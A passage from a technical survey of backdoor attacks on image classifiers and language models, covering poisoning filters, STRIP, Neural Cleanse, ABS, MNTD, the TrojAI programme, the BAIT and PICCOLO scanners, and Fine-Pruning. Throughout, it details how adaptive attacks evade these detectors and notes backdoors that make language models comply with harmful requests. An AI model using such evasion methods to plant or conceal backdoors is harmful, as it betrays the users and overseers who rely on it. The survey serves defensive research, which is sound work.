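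On CIFAR-10, every attack used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. Adaptive blend also added 150 images that contained the trigger but were correctly labelled, and adaptive patch added 300, bringing the totals to 0.6% and 0.9%. Qi and colleagues tested the two 2018 filters and two successors from 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn models how representations vary within and between classes. SPECTRE uses a more robust estimate of that variation to make the spectral signature stand out. Each cell below gives the share of mislabelled poison that the filter removed, then the ASR after retraining.

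| Filter | Ordinary blend | Adaptive blend | BadNets | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 89.0% | –, 76.5% | –, 99.9% | –, 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8%, 58.6% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 76.0% | 100.0%, 1.1% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0%, 87.8% | 0.0%, 78.2% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4%, 5.7% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 100.0%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 94.8% |

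The silhouette score, calculated with knowledge of which images were poisoned, was 0.26 for ordinary blend and 0.11 for adaptive blend. It was 0.47 for BadNets and 0.09 for adaptive patch, but these two scores are not quite comparable because the adaptive attack uses different patches. Qi and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same four patches but no correctly labelled triggered images, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images in this control.

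The adaptive blend attack needed both its correctly labelled images and its weaker, varied triggers. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.1%. Without the weaker, varied triggers, the ASR was only 52.1% before any defence. Using less poison did not hide an ordinary blended attack either. When there were only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

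The results were less uniform on the other datasets. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, adaptive blend used 0.3% mislabelled and 0.3% correctly labelled triggered images. Spectral Signatures removed 43.0% of the mislabelled ones, compared with 70.9% for ordinary blend. Adaptive patch used 0.5% mislabelled and 1% correctly labelled images, and Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the mislabelled ones but also discarded a quarter of the clean data. SPECTRE removed none of the mislabelled images from either adaptive attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, adaptive blend again used 0.3% of each kind, while adaptive patch used 1% mislabelled and 2% correctly labelled images. SPECTRE removed all the poison from the ordinary attacks on Imagenette but none from the adaptive ones.

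### Which failures refute the idea

These attacks stay within the stated threat model, so they break the filters under the rule of Carlini and colleagues. They also show that the latent separability assumption does not hold for data poisoning in general, because an attacker who can only alter data can plant a working backdoor without the clear separation that the filters need.

The attacks by Qi and colleagues do not show that every filter on latent representations must fail. When they told a classifier which images were poisoned, it still found a boundary that partly separated them from the clean ones. A better statistic might use this remaining separation, and the researchers left open whether data poisoning alone could remove it. Their attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

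Other failures in the same experiments came from how the defences were implemented. Activation Clustering removed none of the ordinary blended poison on CIFAR-10, although SPECTRE removed 96.4% of it from the same kind of data, so the poison was separable and Activation Clustering missed it. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, Activation Clustering removed 85.3%. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the ordinary blended poison, while the simpler Spectral Signatures removed 70.9%. SPECTRE cleaned only the class it rated most suspicious in these tests, so it may have cleaned the wrong one.

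A filter can also fail because it reads the wrong layer. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) measured, at each layer, how closely the activations of benign and poisoned images pointed towards the average of the target class. The gap between the two was widest at what they called the critical layer, which was often earlier than the one that existing filters read. By the end of the network, the trigger had sometimes made the activations of poisoned images similar to those of clean ones. On GTSRB, Activation Clustering, which they adapted for run-time use, caught 0.3% of BadNets inputs. Their own filter, which combines three layers near the critical one, caught 99.99% and rejected 6.2% of clean inputs. A defender can correct the choice of layer without giving up the assumption that activations can distinguish poisoned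 examples from clean ones. Researchers still adapt these filters to new uses. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does so for models that process computer code.

### STRIP and the entropy of blended inputs

A filter at run time has to judge a single input, with no training set to compare it with. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the strength of the trigger to detect inputs that contain it. If a white square makes a model answer "aeroplane" whatever else is in the picture, the model should still give that answer after the defender has corrupted the rest of the picture.

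The defender makes $N$ copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean image, and runs them all through the model. An ordinary photograph of a dog blended with a ship gives an uncertain answer, and the answer changes from copy to copy. A triggered photograph keeps giving "aeroplane" with confidence. Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $p_{n,i}$ for copy $n$, the average entropy is

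$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_i p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i}$$

$H$ is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class for every copy, and 1 bit when it always splits the probability evenly between two classes. The defender measures $H$ on clean images, picks a threshold that only a few of them fall below, and rejects any input with a lower value. The method needs no access to the weights, but it does require the trigger to work on any input, as *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) acknowledges in extending STRIP to text and audio.

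An all-to-all backdoor does not meet that condition, because the trigger's effect depends on what else is in the image. Suppose the trigger shifts each CIFAR-10 class to the next in the standard list, so that the model labels a dog as a frog, a ship as a truck, a cat as a deer, a horse as a ship and a frog as a horse. The invented figures below show the model's answers for a photograph of a dog blended with three clean images.

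| Blended with | No trigger | All-to-one trigger | All-to-all trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship | dog 0.5, ship 0.5 | aeroplane 1.0 | frog 0.5, truck 0.5 |
| A cat | dog 0.75, cat 0.25 | aeroplane 1.0 | frog 0.75, deer 0.25 |
| A horse | dog 0.5, horse 0.25, frog 0.25 | aeroplane 1.0 | frog 0.5, ship 0.25, horse 0.25 |
| Average entropy | 1.10 bits | 0 bits | 1.10 bits |

With a threshold of 0.3 bits, STRIP refuses the all-to-one input and accepts the all-to-all one. The two columns with equal entropy contain the same probabilities, assigned to different labels. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so if the backdoor shifts the labels perfectly, no threshold can distinguish a triggered image from a clean one. Adding more copies or choosing different images to blend would not help, because the assumption itself fails.

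Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, measured a similar effect with a trigger that sent two source classes to two different targets. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered inputs that the filter flags). On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 97.3% when the trigger had one target and 8.7% when the target depended on the source class. The lower score implies that STRIP flagged about 5% of triggered inputs, roughly the same as refusing images at random. When Mo and colleagues added correctly labelled triggered images from other classes to this attack, STRIP's score on CIFAR-10 rose back to 94.6%, which does not fit the explanation, although its score on GTSRB fell to 1.9%.

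An attacker who controls training can defeat the entropy test even with a single target. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier method, which trains the model on blended images with random labels. That makes the entropy of clean and triggered inputs overlap, but at abnormally high values that a defender might notice. The paper's own attack instead adds terms to the training objective, and the entropy of both kinds of input then closely matched that of the model before the attack. Adding these terms lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and ASR from 99.97% to 95.16%. STRIP also fails here because it assumes that a working backdoor produces low entropy, and these attacks show that it need not.

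STRIP's poor performance on the ordinary blended attack has a different cause. When Qi and colleagues set it to refuse 10% of clean inputs, it caught only 14.3% of triggered ones. The trigger works on any image, but it is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and laying another picture on top probably weakens it too much to work. Disturbing the image more gently might keep the trigger active, so this looks like a failure of the implementation.

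Attacks designed against latent separability did not necessarily evade STRIP. It caught 99% of adaptive patch inputs carrying the standard pair of run-time patches, which had an ASR of 97.5%. Qi and colleagues then tried weaker triggers on the same model. One combination of patches had an ASR of 59.7%, and STRIP caught 35% of those inputs. A single patch had an ASR of 25.6%, and STRIP caught 5.3%. An attacker can therefore accept a lower success rate in order to be detected less often, and can do this after the model is in use, without touching the training data again.

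### Filters that anticipate the attacks

Mo and colleagues designed TED-LaST, a run-time filter that extends their earlier method, TED, to withstand the attacks of Qi and colleagues. It examines how an input's representation changes from layer to layer instead of where it ends up. At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one in the class that the model predicts. Suppose a backdoored model classifies a dog image containing the trigger as an aeroplane. In an early layer, the image's nearest neighbours are other dogs, and the closest aeroplane might rank 60th. In later layers, the closest aeroplane might rank 45th, 20th and finally 1st, a total change of 59 places. For a real aeroplane, the ranks might be 3, 1, 1 and 1, a total change of 2.

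TED learns which sequences of ranks are normal from clean images of all classes together. Mo and colleagues found that this makes its definition of normal too broad, because an adaptive attack can produce a sequence that would be normal for another class. TED-LaST therefore trains a separate outlier detector for each class. It also gives more weight to layers where images of that class form a distinct group among their nearest neighbours, since small deviations are easier to detect there. The thresholds are set to refuse about 5% of clean inputs.

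The changes raised the F1 score on CIFAR-10 from 69.4% to 93.7% against adaptive blend and from 79.3% to 92.9% against adaptive patch. On GTSRB, the score rose from 95.4% to 96.7% against adaptive blend and from 60.1% to 98.0% against adaptive patch. Mo and colleagues also built harder attacks that combine weakened triggers, correctly labelled triggered images and targets that depend on the source class or trigger strength. TED-LaST's lowest F1 score against any of these was 85.6%, on CIFAR-10. Its precision there was 92.0%, which implies that it missed about one in five triggered inputs. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, it scored between 87.1% and 98.1%.

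These results are evidence that Qi and colleagues had refuted only one form of the assumption, that poisoned examples form their own cluster in one late layer. Their triggered inputs still moved across the network differently from clean inputs.

The main tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, so the scores overstate how well the filter would work where triggers are rare. Suppose only 1,000 of a million inputs carry a trigger, and the filter catches 93% of those while refusing 5% of the rest. It refuses 930 triggered inputs and 49,950 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it refuses carry a trigger. TED-LaST also needs 200 clean, correctly labelled images for every class, or 8,600 for GTSRB, whereas Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need none.

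The tests of the harder attacks may also have been easier to pass than they look. Their baseline poisoning rate was 1%, over three times the rate of mislabelled images in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks. Qi and colleagues had found that more poison makes such attacks easier to detect. Mo and colleagues tested one attack in which the attacker controls the training and generates a different trigger for each image, and TED-LaST separated its triggered inputs perfectly from clean ones. Mo and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks.

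The TED-LaST paper also doesn't test an attacker who targets the defence's own score. Its adaptive attacks are designed to hide the trigger in latent space or vary its target, not to keep the ranks low from the first layers onwards. An attacker with similar data could train a model, compute the ranks, and search for triggers that move an image towards the target class early and gradually. This would probably lower the attack's success rate, as hiding from the older filters did, but someone would have to run the attack to find out by how much.

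## Inspecting a trained model for a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a trained model may need to decide whether to trust it before deploying it, using only the model and a few clean examples. Many detectors for this situation use trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that acts as a trigger. Others compare the model with example models, some clean and some backdoored.

### Neural Cleanse

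Neural Cleanse, from 2019, measures how much of an image has to change before a model gives it a particular label. Making a clean model classify every photograph as an aeroplane takes large changes, because most of the photographs show other things. If the model has a backdoor triggered by a small white square, changing nine pixels is enough.

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number for each pixel from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it). This is the formula of the blended attack with a separate opacity for every pixel. In symbols, the search for target label $t$ is

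$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\ t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the loss $\ell$ is high when the model's answer is not $t$. The last term penalises the size of the mask, weighted by $\lambda$. The optimiser adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ in small steps that lower the total over a set of clean images. The defender repeats the search for every label and gets one mask size for each.

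The next step is to decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small. For a mask of size $x$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|x - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. If the sizes follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a model if its smallest mask has an anomaly index above 2.

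Suppose nine labels in a ten-class model have masks of size 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110, and the tenth, the suspect label, has a mask of size 40. The median is 99. The distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 59, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 4. The suspect's index is $59 / (1.4826 \times 4)$, or about 9.9, and Neural Cleanse flags the model.

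Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, and the suspect's mask is 92. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the suspect's index falls to about 1.2. The smallest mask, at 90, now belongs to a clean label, and its index is only 1.5. The model passes, although its backdoor may work just as well as before. In this example, only a mask smaller than about 87 raises an alarm, so the test can miss a backdoor that needs a large trigger because its mask size is within the normal variation between classes.

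The bell curve does not support reading an index above 2 as a more than 95% chance that a model has a backdoor, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes it that way. The curve implies that about 2.3% of ordinary masks would fall that far below the median. If the ten masks of a clean model varied independently, about one clean model in five would have at least one mask that small.

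Qiu and colleagues used triggers that should have been easy to find, a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image. They first proved that Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with two classes. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, even if one mask is a hundred times the size of the other. This failure comes entirely from the index, so a defender could avoid it by comparing the masks with those of clean two-class models.

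The search itself worked less well on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four network designs on both CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, and every backdoor had an ASR above 99%. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs, which used the shallowest design. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the recovered patterns looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. With only one pair for each combination of design and dataset, these results can't show how often the method fails on deep networks, but they show that it can fail even when the trigger is small and simple.

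*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger that works on nearly every image, regardless of the trigger's size. The defender chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters or warps. The search starts with a random member of that family, makes a small change, and keeps it if the trigger's score improves. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it avoid settling on a weak trigger. The score is a smoothed version of the ASR, because a slightly better trigger may not yet flip the label of any image. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it can test a model whose weights are hidden. *DeBackdoor* reports almost perfect detection across its tests, but the defender must have thought of the right family of triggers.

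### ABS and the compromised neuron

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), published in 2019, assumes that a backdoor works through one neuron or a very small group of them. The defender runs clean images through the model, changes the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. A neuron that can sharply raise one label's score becomes a candidate. For each of the ten strongest candidates, ABS searches for an input change that activates the neuron. ABS reports a backdoor if one of these changes forces the target label on more than 88% of other clean images, which is the threshold in the released code.

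A trigger that needs two features together breaks this assumption. In an invented example, the trigger is a white square plus a blue stripe, and a different neuron responds to each. A photograph of a dog scores 10 points higher for "dog" than for "aeroplane". Each neuron adds at most 6 points to "aeroplane", so either feature alone leaves "dog" ahead by 4, but both together put "aeroplane" ahead by 2. ABS tests the neurons one at a time and may well select both as candidates, but activating only one of them never changes the label. ABS could still succeed if a later layer had a neuron that responded only to the combination and the defender tested that layer.

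Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that even simple triggers often spread their effect over many neurons. ABS detected their backdoors when half the training images were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 11%, the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time, but the triggers ABS recovered fell below the 88% threshold. They argue that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons. Most attacks poison much less than 11% of the images, so ABS worked under conditions that an attacker has little reason to create.

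Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned clean models on poisoned data while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value, which forces the backdoor to use many neurons. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best trigger that ABS recovered worked on 21.8% of images for the backdoored model and 21.2% for the clean one. The real trigger worked on 99.8% of images for the backdoored model. They present their tests as separate from attacks designed against a defence, but this one targets the central assumption of ABS and requires the attacker to control training. The result at 11% poisoning is better evidence that ABS fails even without a specially designed attack.

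### Learning from example models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) uses a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs, without searching for a trigger. To train the classifier, the defender trains thousands of small models, some clean and some with backdoors of many kinds, and collects their outputs on the same set of inputs. The defender then gives those inputs to the suspect model, and the classifier returns a score.

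MNTD's designers measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. This measures how well a detector ranks a group of models, but checking a single model also requires a threshold, and Qiu and colleagues could not find a usable one. They set the threshold at the median score of the models used to train the classifier. In one case this was −4.69, while the test models had median scores of about 16 or 17, so nearly all of them scored above it. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5% in every case they tried, which is close to chance.

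The scores had shifted because the released code trained the two sets of models differently. The models used to train the classifier were trained on 2% of the data for 100 passes, and the test models on half the data for 4 passes. When Qiu and colleagues trained only the clean CIFAR-10 test models for longer, 8 passes instead of 4, ROC-AUC fell almost to 0.5 for patch triggers. It was 0.13 with a larger network when the clean models were trained for 100 passes and the backdoored ones for 50. A value that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked the clean models as more suspicious. Its scores seem to have reflected how thoroughly each model had been trained.

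### The TrojAI tests

The TrojAI programme tested both kinds of detector on a much larger scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The US standards institute NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and their tasks included classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games and spotting malicious PDF files.

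The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. Research teams received labelled example models, built a detector, and sent it to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran the detector without a network connection on test models that the teams had never seen, and it had to return the probability that each one contained a backdoor. The teams could not inspect the test models by hand or adjust a threshold after seeing the answers. In most rounds, NIST also kept a second set of unseen models in reserve. In the round that its analysts examined for overfitting, detectors often did better on the example models than on the test models. They did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the reserve, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

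The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on the parameters of the example models. One version tests how well each weight separately distinguishes clean from backdoored models, keeps the best 1,000, and combines them in a logistic regression. The trained classifier can then check a new model with a fraction of the computing that trigger inversion needs.

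This works best when all the models began as copies of the same pretrained network. The neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does, so weights at the same position in two models have no particular relation if the models started from different random weights. Sorting the weights in each layer by value removes the dependence on order. On small digit classifiers trained from random starts, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of models that shared a pretrained starting point, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, because the order carried useful information.

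The results for object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, show how much weight analysis relies on similar examples. In a 2022 round with two network designs and a single dataset, weight analysis and the best trigger inversion both reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96. In a 2023 round with more varied datasets and designs, weight analysis using logistic regression scored 0.52 and trigger inversion 0.93. Weight analysis did better than trigger inversion in a 2022 image-classification round, with 0.99 against 0.86. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less effective as models grew, and they judge trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach. Trigger inversion also produces evidence that someone else can check by testing whether the recovered trigger works, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

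Trigger inversion is slow, however. In the first object-detection round, each detector had 10 minutes per model, and older methods such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took 50 hours on average because they had many combinations of object, location and label to try. The winning teams put much of their effort into reducing the search. One method, K-Arm, works on all the labels in turn and gives more time to those whose masks are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62–99%.

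Results also varied widely between versions of trigger inversion. In an image-classification round of February 2021, three teams using it scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. A poor result from one version is therefore weak evidence against the method in general.

The programme's researchers studied models that answer questions about pictures, with a backdoor that needed one trigger in the image and another in the question. Searching for either trigger alone runs into the same problem as ABS with its two features. A method called TIJO searches for both together, and it raised ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Trigger inversion still worked, but only after the defenders had learned that the trigger might have two parts.

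### Detectors outside their own round

NIST tested detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from each round. Many did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team's February detectors failed on the models from both earlier rounds. But a third team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

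These comparisons used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers 0.5 for every model scores 0.69. A detector that still ranks models correctly can score badly if its probabilities are too extreme for the new round, so poor calibration may explain some of these failures. TrojAI later added ROC-AUC as a main measure to avoid this problem. But MNTD showed that a detector that ranks well may still be of little use to someone who has to set a threshold for a single model.

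In their chapter on lessons learned, Reese and colleagues say that overfitting remained a problem throughout the programme, although later detectors generalised better. Many detectors coped with changes in network design and source dataset, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. This matches what Qiu and colleagues found with MNTD. Such sensitivity is a serious weakness because a person who downloads a model rarely knows how it was trained.

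Some detectors did transfer. One, which examined how game-playing agents respond to small changes in what they observe, scored 0.99 in its original environments and 0.98 in new ones without adjustment. Combining detectors from different teams also helped. In the December 2020 round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on reserved models, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. The teams' detectors evidently made different mistakes. According to the lessons-learned chapter, the benefit of combining detectors was less consistent on reserved models than on test models.

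### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's official sets included only backdoors that worked reliably. A real attacker may accept a trigger that works one time in three, for instance if many people use the model and the attacker can try repeatedly. NIST had trained some models with weaker backdoors and left them out of the official sets. The evaluators could use these models to test whether the detectors would find weaker backdoors.

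In a question-answering round from 2023, official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the triggered answers matched the attacker's. The evaluators also ran every submitted detector on weaker backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that had learned from strong backdoors still found most of the weak ones.

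In a 2024 language-model round, every trigger in the official models had to have an attack success rate above 95%, and the four best detectors each had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on those models. Their results varied on 12 models with weaker backdoors, where the worst did about as well as guessing.

The official test set in this round also had only 12 models. If half of them are backdoored, there are 36 pairs to rank, and moving one backdoored model from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers ROC-AUC by 0.17. A perfect score is very unlikely to be luck, since random ranking would produce one in 924 attempts, but it is not enough to tell an excellent detector from a good one. The sizes of the drops are equally uncertain. Together, the two rounds refute the general claim that weak backdoors escape detectors trained on strong ones, but a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee that a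 detector will catch weak ones.

### Natural trojans

A clean model can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, although some of the evaluators preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had planted them. An attacker can still use one. In Reese and colleagues' hypothetical example, a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could build a pitch on its base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

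The evaluators looked for signs of natural trojans in clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as backdoored. Across the first 12 rounds, the detectors flagged 126 of 1,730 clean models this way, or about 7%. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs, and in some rounds, but not all, the flagged models had gone through stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. A shared false alarm does not prove that a model contains a natural trojan.

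A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers from one round. The evaluators searched clean and backdoored models for small patches, covering 5–15% of the sign, that would make the model misread it. In the backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. After the evaluators removed those cases, the remaining patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model. None succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses were a different class of problem from backdoors and had not distorted the programme's scores.

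That gap is harder for a defender to see, because a search may recover only an approximation of the planted trigger. Some attackers train a backdoor to respond to one exact pattern and ignore similar ones. In object detectors with such backdoors, the recovered triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, and patches could also work more than 50% of the time on clean models. ODSCAN, a backdoor detector from the programme, therefore also checks how confident the model is in the label that the patch produces. An attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor narrows the gap further.

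Another method, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish planted triggers from ordinary differences between classes by their effect on neurons. Suppose a search finds a patch that makes the model mistake one kind of sign for another. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between clean images of the two signs also swaps their labels. If the patch works mostly through the same neurons, it probably exploits an ordinary difference between the signs; otherwise, someone may have planted it. Adding this check raised the accuracy of ABS by 17–41%.

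A false-alarm rate means little unless the evaluator says whether the detector is meant to find only planted backdoors or any highly successful trigger. If it is meant to find only planted backdoors, flagging a natural trojan is an error. Popovic and colleagues treat any highly successful trigger as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental, so by their definition the same alarm is correct. A company deciding whether to put a classifier in a car should care about both kinds of trigger, but to decide whether to accuse its supplier of sabotage, it needs to know which kind it has found.

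### Recovering triggers from language models

Searching for a text trigger is harder than searching for an image patch, because an optimiser can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but there is no small step from "cat" towards "horse". PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text classifiers, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. This usually produces a set of likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It scored about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored.

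For models that generate text, the most successful scanner in the programme was BAIT, which looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. One of its test backdoors made a model reply "Michael! He is the best!" In training, such a model learns to follow each word of the reply with the next, and this link remains even when the trigger is absent. BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary prompts, each followed by a possible first word of the reply. After "Michael", a backdoored model tends to continue with "! He is the best!" regardless of the prompt, whereas a clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if it finds a sequence that the model reliably completes.

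On 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of five older methods. BAIT does not need the weights, so the test could include three commercial models that outsiders can use only through an interface. BAIT also scored 1.0 on the official set of 12 models in the 2024 language-model round, and scored 1.0 again without adjustment after the organisers revised that round.

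BAIT's mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the attacker trained the model and on averages over many prompts. In practice a scanner can use only a limited number of prompts, so the correct next word may not rank first, and BAIT follows several candidates at each step. A more basic limit is that BAIT looks for a fixed piece of text. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or switch languages, as two of those planted by Souly and colleagues did. Their output depends on the prompt, so there may be no fixed sequence for BAIT to find.

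Another scanner, which also scored perfectly on the 2024 round, looks for pairs of text fragments that the model seems to have memorised together. It relies on the trigger and the response appearing in training as a rare, distinctive sequence. An attacker who uses a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger might leave no such sequence. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers, together with the enormous number of possible inputs, an unsolved problem for language models. TrojAI did not test detectors on the largest commercial models, on models trained to reason at length, or on agents that act on a user's behalf.

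## Removing a backdoor from an image classifier

Someone who finds a backdoor in a downloaded classifier can throw the model away and train a new one, but people often download models because they can't afford to train them. They can instead repair the model with a small set of clean images, usually without knowing the trigger. But even if the trigger stops working, the network may keep most of what it learned about the trigger, and an attacker may then be able to restore the backdoor.

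### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images in the hope that the network will forget the unused backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explained why it may not. The neurons that respond to a trigger are often dormant on clean images, meaning that they output zero. A dormant neuron doesn't affect the network's answer, so training on clean images provides no signal to change its weights. Fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector, from 77.0% to 43.5% on a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser. The face recogniser's backdoor therefore can't have relied on dormant neurons alone.

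More aggressive fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but also does more damage to accuracy on clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended backdoor on 500 clean images. Doubling the learning rate cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 47.2% to 10.2%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%.

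Fine-Pruning deletes dormant neurons before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns). The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen too far. Fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

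Liu and colleagues first tried pruning without fine-tuning and allowed accuracy to fall by about 4%. The attack success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They then designed an attack against their own method. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same neurons have to handle both clean and triggered inputs. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back, adjusted so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes this network deletes the restored neurons first, which leaves the backdoor in place. On the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time further pruning stopped the trigger from working.

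Fine-Pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning and is meant to cover both cases. Pruning deletes the dormant neurons if the backdoor is in them, and fine-tuning on clean images changes the weights of any neurons that the backdoor shares with the legitimate task. For faces and speech, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 2% or less against both the ordinary attack and the one designed against pruning. For traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, it left 28.8% and 36.6% respectively. Liu and colleagues said that they had no strong guarantee. The attacker chooses the starting weights for fine-tuning and might find some that lead to a nearby solution with the backdoor intact.

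Fine-Pruning can also fail without a specially designed attack. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested it against six attacks on a small network and found an average remaining ASR of 67.0%, compared with 37.4% for plain fine-tuning. BadNets still had an ASR of 99.7%. They suspected that the last convolutional layer had so few neurons that most served both the backdoor and the legitimate task. On the larger network that Wu and Wang used, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5.3% but left that of the blended attack at 65.4%. Veldanda and Garg also found that changing the attacker's training settings was enough to defeat the method. Together, these results suggest that a defender can't assume that a backdoor occupies its own dormant neurons.

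### Neural Attention Distillation

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) keeps every neuron and changes where the network responds in an image. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images and uses this copy as the teacher. The defender then trains the original network, the student, to classify the same images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps.

A convolutional layer produces a set of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly one feature appears at each position. The attention map adds up the squares of these values over all $C$ channels:

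$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

If two channels have values 3 and 1 at one position and 0 and 2 at another, the map's values at those positions are $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ and $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. NAD scales each map to length 1, sums the distances between the teacher's and student's maps at several layers, and adds $\beta$ times this sum to the classification loss.

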